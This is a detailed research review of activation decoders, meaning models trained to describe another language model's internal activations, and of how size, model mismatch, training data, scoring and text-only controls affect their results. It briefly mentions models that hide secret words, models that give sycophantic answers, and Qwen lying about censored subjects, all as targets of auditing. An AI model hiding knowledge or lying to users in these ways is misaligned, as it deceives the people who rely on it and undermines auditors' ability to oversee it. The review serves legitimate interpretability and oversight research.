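Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came close to testing the effect of decoder size with a fixed target model. They trained several models to describe directions in the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These decoders included the target model itself and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The training data were sparse autoencoder features, each paired with a short description of the text that activates it.

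The team tested the decoders on held-out features and on two kinds of input absent from training: full activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. For the features, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each description matched the reference. For the other inputs, the score is the correlation between the true pattern of activity across a text and the pattern a language model predicts from the description. All scores are multiplied by 100.

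| Decoder for Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random translation | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

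The 70-billion-parameter decoder was nearly nine times as large as the target but did no better than the target on any of these measures. On full activations, it did worse than even the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, although that model had an advantage because the researchers inserted each activation at five strengths and kept the best description.

The larger model scored poorly at least partly because of how the target's activations were converted for it. A matrix converts each 4,096-number activation from the target into the 8,192 numbers that the larger model takes as input. When the matrix started with random values, the score on full activations was 12.6. Fitting the matrix in advance on web text, so that its output resembled the larger model's own activations on the same text, raised the score to 33.8 without changing the decoder's size. The random version was at a particular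 disadvantage because LoRA training allows only limited changes to the matrix, so much of it probably stayed random.

The result shows that a mismatch between decoder and target can outweigh a large difference in size. It doesn't prove that larger models are worse at decoding activations, because an even better translation might raise the score further. In an earlier experiment, a Ministral decoder did badly on activations from Llama 3, which suggested the same effect of mismatch for models of different families.

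Li, Guo and colleagues found that decoders generally did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, however, the same model scored 43 as a decoder on held-out features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57. The two have similar activations, and the researchers attribute the gain to abilities added by instruction tuning. This is some evidence that a more capable decoder does better when its activations are already similar to the target's, though here the added capability came from extra training, not size.

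### More data closes only part of the gap

Li, Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for two decoders of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, both reading the Llama model. They compared the full training set, which has about 131,000 features for each of 31 layers (roughly 4 million in total), with a set of 1,024 features per layer (about 32,000 in total).

With the small set, the Llama decoder scored about 54 on held-out features, which was 71% of its score with the full set. The Qwen decoder scored about 25, or 35% of its score with the full set. The gap between them was nearly 30 points with the small set and 6 with the full set. Qwen could learn to read another model's features, but it needed far more examples than Llama.

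The gap stayed wide on full activations, which neither decoder had trained on. Llama scored about 44 with the small set and 50 with the full set, while Qwen went from about 10 to 21. More feature examples taught Qwen to handle inputs like those in its training, but much less of this skill carried over to a new kind of input. A size experiment with mixed pairs would therefore need tests that differ from the training data, because a foreign decoder could look almost as good as a native one on familiar questions.

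### Separating the reader from the target

In another task, Li, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B explain both themselves and each other. The researchers replaced some of the target's activations on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from a matching sentence about Rome. The decoder received the sentence and the replacement activation, and had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. These are the percentages of exactly correct predictions:

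| Target | Qwen decoder | Llama decoder | Matching decoder without the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 48.6% | 45.2% |

Both decoders read both targets, so averages can separate the effects of the target, the decoder, and whether a model is reading itself. Accuracy was 13.9 percentage points higher for predictions about Qwen than for predictions about Llama. It was 8.4 points higher when a model read itself than when it read the other model. Averaged over the two targets, the two decoders differed in accuracy by only 1.5 points.

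When each model read its own activations, Qwen led by 15.4 points, but nearly all of that lead came from having Qwen as the target. The researchers built the questions separately for each target, so the Qwen questions may just have been easier. If the researchers had tested only these self-reading pairs, the lead would have looked like evidence that Qwen was the better decoder. The LatentQA size curve contains only such pairs, so it could mislead in the same way.

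In the last column, each decoder trained on the same task but did not receive the replacement activation. It still beat the other model's decoder, which did receive it. Much of the advantage of self-explanation must therefore come from a model's ability to predict its own behaviour from the text, rather than from reading activations.

Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so this comparison does not directly test the effect of size. Li, Guo and colleagues leave open how the decoder's capacity and the target's complexity affect the advantage. Repeating the crossed design with models of several sizes from one family would be a good way to find out.

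An earlier paper, *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024), had already paired a small decoder with a larger target. It trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to answer yes/no questions about activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then tested whether Phi-2 could tell that Llama was lying, a task absent from its training. After training only on the sentiment of film reviews, Phi-2 was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding questions about emotions and languages to the training lowered its accuracy to roughly 50%.

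These scores are averages of just two runs. The experiment suggests that a smaller model from another family can extract something useful, but it doesn't show how much that model misses, because Costarelli and colleagues did not train a Llama decoder for comparison.

### Why the Activation Oracles don't form a size curve

The scores of the four Activation Oracles from Karvonen and colleagues don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models come from four different developers, the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 isn't public, and only two of the tests cover all four. Scores on one of those tests, PersonaQA, also depend on how well each target model learned the invented biographies during fine-tuning, which could vary for reasons unrelated to the decoder. Haiku's much higher PersonaQA score therefore can't be attributed to size, especially as its decoders were trained differently.

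Training differed even among the three open-weight decoders. Karvonen and colleagues used batches of 64 examples for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, to make better use of their hardware, and batches of 16 for the others. One pass through a million examples therefore gave the Llama decoder about 15,600 updates instead of 62,500, at the same learning rate. They also ran it at reduced numerical precision. If it was undertrained as a result, its scores would understate the benefit of size.

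The best settings can also change with size. Inserting activations after the first layer instead of the second lowered the Llama decoder's scores by 1% to 11% on three tests, but made no significant difference to the training loss for Qwen and Gemma. Settings tuned on small models may therefore work less well on a larger one. Pan and colleagues used the first layer throughout, which could have affected their 70-billion-parameter result, although they also used a different insertion formula.

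Niclas Luick's single-layer baselines offer a cleaner comparison because they cover two sizes of Qwen3. They averaged about 65% on the held-out classification datasets at 4 billion parameters and 70% at 8 billion, although the decoder and target again grew together. When given activations from six layers at once, the smaller decoder scored higher than the larger single-layer one, so on this test, changing the input helped more than doubling the size of both models.

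### What a larger decoder costs

Training an Activation Oracle costs roughly in proportion to its size:

| Model | Training time | Hours per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 H100-hours | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours | 1.3 |

One training run at 70 billion parameters takes about as many GPU-hours as nine runs at 8 billion, or one 8-billion-parameter run with nine times as much data. The hours are not strictly equivalent, because the chips and numerical precision differed. The smaller model is the obvious choice for research on training recipes, since nine runs could test several ideas or show how much results vary by chance.

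An auditor examining a 70-billion-parameter model can't make the same saving by training a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model as the decoder. The smaller decoder would need the larger model's activations to be translated, and the experiments that paired a decoder with a different model suggest that it could lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

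## Do better scores mean that the decoder reads activations better?

Better scores don't always mean that the decoder reads activations better. A decoder can lower its loss by learning more about ordinary text, and it can raise its test scores by reconstructing the input or answering in a different style. The strong scaling law that Bauer and colleagues found for context prediction loss may reflect little more than surface statistics.

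### What a lower loss can mean

Surface statistics are regularities such as grammar, stock phrases and the usual vocabulary of a subject. As an invented example, suppose a context prediction answer has 100 tokens, and only five of them depend on something the target model inferred. If the average loss per token falls from 2.00 to 1.90, the total loss over the answer falls by 10. The same loss curve would result whether the decoder made each of the other 95 tokens 11% more probable or made each of the five informative tokens about seven times as probable.

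Pan and colleagues found a closer link between loss and ability. Their larger models had a lower loss and were also better at identifying hidden personas. This is compatible with the finding above, partly because the tasks differ. LatentQA's questions and the persona test are both about the instructions a model received, so much of what lowers the loss also helps on the test. Predicting the next words of a web page has less in common with most of the questions a user would ask.

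Model size could also have produced both improvements separately, because a larger model knows more about famous people and writes better English.

A large difference in loss can still reveal a problem with training. For their 70-billion-parameter Llama decoder, Karvonen and colleagues found that the insertion layer with better test scores also lowered training loss by about 10%.

### Can a model do as well from the text alone?

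Li and colleagues, whose Ministral decoder could barely read Llama 3's activations, also tested whether decoders need activations to score well. They trained a LatentQA decoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested it on six categories of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions along with the input text.

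For a third comparison, they trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text. The average scores were almost identical:

| What the answering model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations (LatentQA decoder) | 64% |
| The input text | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

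With Ministral as both target and decoder, the decoder scored 61% and the model that read the text scored 68%. These results show that the questions are a poor test of reading activations, because text inversion is enough for a good score, but they don't prove that the decoder used it.

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, the test of invented biographical facts, to remove this ambiguity. It has three versions. In the original, the facts suit the apparent origin of the person's name. In the shuffled version they don't, and in the fantasy version the people and the facts are made up, including the countries and foods.

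| Version | LatentQA decoder | Ordinary Llama with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over six attributes. On the shuffled version, the decoder's accuracy ranged from 0% to 8% and didn't differ significantly from the text-only model's on any attribute. When the decoder read a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it was guessing from the names.

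The zero on the fantasy version is less surprising, because the decoder had to produce invented words it had never seen. Li and colleagues therefore taught the decoder the fantasy facts before training it on LatentQA. They used a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible values per attribute, so a random guess would be right at least 10% of the time. The decoder averaged 24% when the target had also learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. The target's knowledge made no visible difference, so the decoder was probably answering from facts it had learned itself.

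These findings all concern decoders with about 8 billion parameters, trained only on LatentQA. Li and colleagues leave open whether larger models would report a target's knowledge more faithfully.

### How far do the Activation Oracle results answer the objection?

Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version of PersonaQA. Their decoders had never seen the facts, so reconstructing the name would not help them answer. The rise from about 5% to 14% on the open-weight models and the 35% score on Haiku are therefore good evidence that the decoders can read something beyond the text.

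They also tested the decoder on comparing two models. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the decoder the difference between the two models' activations on the first ten tokens. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 used the decoder's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

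The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for roughly identifying the subject. The request for a joke has nothing to do with finance or medicine, so text inversion couldn't supply the answer. An existing method that analyses the same differences did about as well, and agents that could only question the models did slightly worse.

Fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read. Narrow fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations in a similar direction, and a decoder might detect this shift without being able to follow an ordinary model's reasoning. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) raises this possibility after an experiment that added a pirate direction to a model's activations. At a low strength, the model's reply looked normal and another language model that read it noticed no change, but the decoder described the model as thinking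 about "the mysteries of the sea".

The fine-tuning data for the Taboo and User Gender models was 90% ordinary chat, which was meant to limit this problem. Even so, success on these models may not carry over to models that haven't been fine-tuned to hold a secret.

Too few of PersonaQA's 100 people share each favourite food or sport to train a linear probe, so there is no independent estimate of how much information the activations contain. The closest figure is the 25% that probes averaged on the 200-person fantasy dataset, but guessing is easier there, so it can't be compared directly with the 14%.

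The target models' recall of the facts also depends on how the question is asked. They answer over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, barely better than guessing. A model might retrieve a person's favourite food only when writing the kind of biography it saw in training. If so, its activations at the person's name may contain too little about food for any decoder to do well.

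Oddly, the decoders for Llama and Qwen beat the fine-tuned models whose activations they read on the yes/no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the decoders may have access to information that the fine-tuned models cannot easily use. The decoders' extensive training on yes/no questions could also have helped.

This uncertainty affects the scaling results too. If PersonaQA scores stopped rising as the training set grew, the decoder might have stopped improving, or it might have extracted everything the activations contained.

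### A decoder with the text but no activations

For ordinary models, the most informative comparison would be with a second decoder trained on the same questions but given text instead of activations. It should get all the text the target model had read when the activations were recorded, because those activations can contain information from all of it.

The control is hard to beat because the decoder starts as a copy of the target. When it reads the same text, it computes much the same activations, and training can teach it to use them. A tie would therefore show only that supplying the activations had no advantage over supplying the text for these questions, not that the first decoder relied on text inversion.

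Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in their project, and the two decoders performed similarly. They are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. They argue that even if performance were similar on every task, decoders would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, and for auditing a different model. But decoders would be no more useful for monitoring than a model trained to read the text.

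The control could not do well on Taboo, because the text doesn't contain the secret word and a copy of the original model never learned it. So even if the decoder tied with the control on ordinary reasoning, it might still be able to read fine-tuned models.

Two other experiments come close to this control. In one, Li, Guo and colleagues tested how well models predict the effect of a changed activation. Supplying that activation raised accuracy by only 4.1 percentage points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, even though the inserted activation could not be identified from the text alone.

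In their study of factual questions, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on LatentQA with text in place of activations. When tested on reconstructed text, it averaged 54%, 10 points below the decoder. But an ordinary Llama scored 64% on the same reconstructions, so the training seems to have made the copy worse at this task.

An easier check is to remove the activations from a trained decoder's input. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with questions about censorship in Qwen, which often refuses to discuss or lies about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Across three subjects, the decoder detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made it worse. But the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and already contains the censored facts, so a correct answer is no evidence that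 it read them from the target's activations.

A text-only control would be especially useful at several training set sizes. Suppose extra data raised a decoder's accuracy from 40% to 60%, and the text-only version's from 38% to 58% (invented numbers). The decoder would have become much better at answering the questions, but having activations would still add only 2 points. The LatentQA curves and the Activation Oracle comparisons have no text-only line, so they don't show whether the decoders got better at reading activations or only at answering from the text.

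### Failures on ordinary reasoning

Jakkli and colleagues tested the published decoders on models that had not been fine-tuned to hide anything. Most of their experiments used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 while it was reasoning. The decoder often gave vague answers. For example, it described the model as "uncertain about its calculations", which would suit almost any mathematics problem. Another language model classified 49.4% of the decoder's answers to 77 questions as generic.

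| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model writes it | Gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem |
| Detect an answer influenced by the user's preference | Close to chance in most positions |
| Identify what information is missing from a problem | At most 1 correct in 54 |
| Explain why the model is about to reconsider | About 10% correct and specific, or 5% after removing answers that could be guessed from the text |

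The arithmetic result may understate how well the decoder read the activations. Jakkli and colleagues point out that the decoder could have ranked the right number high among its possible answers, but they didn't check.

The missing-information test controls for text inversion by keeping the words the same. The target model worked on either a complete problem, such as one that gave a swimming pool's length and width, or an incomplete version that gave only the pool's floor area. The researchers copied neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's work on the complete problem into its work on the incomplete one, and gave the decoder activations from those phrases.

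The words were identical, but the target's earlier context differed. If the decoder could detect that difference, it should have reported missing information more often for the incomplete problems. It did so 57% of the time for the incomplete problems and 59% for the complete ones, and gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

In a similar experiment, the researchers changed the reason a model was about to reconsider its answer but kept the words at the tested position the same. The decoder correctly changed its explanation in eight of 15 cases. But in all eight, the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before that position, so the decoder may only have recovered nearby text.

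Some results were better. The decoder picked the correct reason for a change of approach from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the corresponding words. But there were just 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The decoder was also clearly better at predicting neighbouring tokens, a task close to what it had trained on.

Jakkli and colleagues think the training data and methods probably caused the failures, rather than a fundamental limit. They recommend training on a model's reasoning, on more varied tasks relevant to safety, and on examples that teach the decoder to admit uncertainty.

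Bauer and colleagues have since tested part of this advice. Their questions about chains of thought and their use of the target's own text both raised scores. Scores also improved significantly on a test that gives the decoder activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. This is encouraging, but the answers can differ without being correct. The activations also carry information about earlier text, so a decoder could pass by reconstructing more of that text.

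### How the scoring changes the result

Bauer and colleagues argue that poor calibration explains much of the decoders' apparent failure to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Decoders based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. A decoder that always answers "No" gets exactly half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right, even if it assigns a higher probability to "Yes" when "Yes" is correct than when "No" is correct.

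A measure called AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can reveal this hidden information. For each example, researchers subtract the decoder's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". They then compare every example where the correct answer is "Yes" with every example where it is "No":

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋)

Here s₊ is the difference in scores for a randomly chosen "Yes" example, and s₋ is the difference for a randomly chosen "No" example. Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

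Suppose a decoder gives "Yes" probabilities of 40%, 35% and 20% for three sycophantic replies, and 30%, 10% and 5% for three honest ones (invented numbers). All six are below 50%, so it answers "No" every time and its accuracy is 50%. But if each sycophantic reply is paired with each honest one, the sycophantic reply has the higher probability in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

On one sycophancy test, the original Activation Oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also found that AUC changed less than accuracy with the wording of the question, and they recommend AUC for yes/no tests.

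A larger or more varied training set can raise accuracy without improving AUC. If it merely stops the decoder from favouring "No", accuracy could go from 50% to 75% while the decoder ranks examples no better than before. Adding the balanced classification questions to the Activation Oracle's training could have had some of this effect on its yes/no scores. Better calibration still helps a user who has only one reply to check, because they would need examples with known answers to choose a better cutoff themselves.

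The reply about calibration doesn't fully account for the findings of Jakkli and colleagues, who already reported AUC. The decoder scored about 0.55 in their summary, and 0.60 when it read a whole response. A probe scored 0.77, but that is probably too high because they tested it on its own training data. If they calculated the decoder's AUC from its final yes/no answers instead of its probabilities, a tendency to answer "No" would still have pulled the result towards 0.5.

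Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. Jakkli and colleagues used ten prompts that stated the user's preference and ten that didn't. With one response per prompt, an AUC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a true value of 0.83 would be within two standard errors.

A decoder's score also depends on how many activations it receives at test time. Bauer and colleagues asked the original Activation Oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack (revise its reasoning). The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Jakkli and colleagues supplied only a handful of activations in their backtracking test, so they may have underestimated the decoder.

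Invented details also became less common, roughly linearly, as the number of activations rose. The relevant information may be spread over many tokens, in which case a single activation isn't enough. In Taboo, however, the activation at the start of the reply works better than the full sequence.

Giving the decoder more activations also makes text inversion easier. To check for this, Bauer and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3-8B the full text and the same question. The decoder matched the ordinary model with about 20 activations and beat it with 50. This is some evidence of an advantage over reading the text, but the ordinary model wasn't trained on such questions, so the comparison can't replace the trained text-only control.

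Comparisons of training sets should therefore use the same number of activations and the same scoring method. Otherwise, a change in the test could be mistaken for an effect of the training data.

### Have other researchers reproduced the results?

The evidence on LatentQA is mixed. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) wanted to compare LatentQA with their own method for representing scientific papers. They say they could not reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint, but do not explain what went wrong. They report no scores for it because a broken baseline would have made their method look better than it was.

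Li and colleagues had more success training LatentQA decoders with the released code and default settings, making only minimal changes to get the code to run. They say that a default run gave results consistent with the original paper. This supports the training method but doesn't show whether the released checkpoint works.

Neither attempt checks the LatentQA scaling curves, because a single run at full size doesn't show how the loss changes with the amount of data.

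The Activation Oracle recipe has had more follow-up. Repeated baseline runs by Bauer and colleagues suggest that it works reliably at 50 million tokens, and more data also helped in Niclas Luick's multi-layer experiments. But Karvonen and Luick both co-wrote the paper by Bauer and colleagues, and Luick reused most of the original training tasks, so neither project is an independent replication of the original scaling comparison.
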